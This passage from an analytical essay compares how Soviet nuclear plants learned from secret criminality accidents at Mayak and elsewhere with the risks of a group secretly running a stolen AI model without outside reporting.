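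There is better evidence that the Soviet plants learned from their own accidents. Before the first accident, nearly all their process vessels had unsafe shapes, because these allowed higher production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of these vessels. Soviet and Russian plants had 11 accidents through the end of 1968 and only two in the next 31 years. American accidents became rare at about the same time, so keeping failures out of the public record did not prevent a large organisation from improving.

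### What it cost to learn alone

The Soviet plants sometimes learned through serious accidents. After a fatal accident at Mayak in April 1957, the staff wanted to know how much uranium solution their vessels could safely hold. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, experimental results that would have answered this were not available in Russia at the time, so Mayak built its own apparatus to measure the limit.

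On 2 January 1958, the experimenters finished a measurement and began to drain the vessel into small bottles, as their procedure required. Draining was slow, and they judged the remaining solution safe, so they unbolted the vessel and three of them lifted it to pour the rest out. The movement changed the shape of the liquid, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. All three died within six days, and a colleague standing 2.5 metres away later lost her sight.

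American laboratories had been doing similar experiments since at least 1951. In the two accidents at Oak Ridge, in 1954 and 1956, shielding and remote controls kept everyone's dose below 1 rem. The three workers at Mayak each received about 6,000 rad, several thousand times as much. With the American measurements, Mayak might not have needed its experiment, although the first compilations of such data were only starting to appear in the late 1950s. A secret operator that has to investigate a fault by itself could likewise cause harm while doing so.

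Soviet plants also seem to have shared lessons poorly with one another. In January 1963, a supervisor at the Siberian Chemical Combine recorded a uranium content that was a tenth of the true value. An operator later telephoned the laboratory for a test result that should have exposed the error, but the laboratory gave him the figure for a different vessel. The plant then collected over 2.5 kilograms of uranium in one vessel, which set off a chain reaction.

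In December 1965, an operator at Mayak telephoned a laboratory about batch 1726 and got the result for batch 1826, which contained about 138 times less uranium. He loaded more than seven times the permitted amount, with the same outcome as in the earlier accident, less than three years before. McLaughlin and colleagues don't say whether anybody at Mayak had heard about the first accident, so it is unclear whether the warning never reached the plant or reached it and didn't help.

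### How far the comparison holds for a secret operator

The Soviet nuclear programme was a huge state system with several plants, its own research institutes and its own investigators. By the end of 1968 it had 11 accidents to learn from, and it could afford to replace almost all its vessels. A state body running a stolen model might have comparable resources, but a small criminal group would not. The Soviet improvement therefore shows what a secretive organisation can achieve with a lot of money and experience, but we can infer little from it about a group without them.

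An accident at Mayak also usually depended on a particular arrangement of tanks, pipes and working habits that no American plant shared exactly. But a stolen copy of a model has the same weights as the original, so if a failure comes from the weights, the developer's customers may be exposed to the same fault. A missing report about it could matter more to them than a missing Soviet report did to an engineer at Oak Ridge. If the failure comes from the group's own software or permissions, the nuclear comparison is closer, and the report would mostly add another example of a known problem.

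Western analysts also knew that the Soviet Union was processing plutonium, so they could assume there had been accidents even though they could not count them. After an undetected model theft, nobody outside the group would know that there was an operation that might be having accidents.

The nuclear record was also recoverable. The joint review took nearly eight years and was possible only because the Soviet Union had collapsed, some of the original notes had survived, and people who remembered the accidents were willing to talk. One specialist from Mayak spent two evenings in Los Alamos answering questions after full days of other work. Some details were still lost, such as the dimensions of the plutonium ingots in the 1978 accident. A secret operator could delete its logs in minutes, and its members would have strong reasons never to discuss what they saw.
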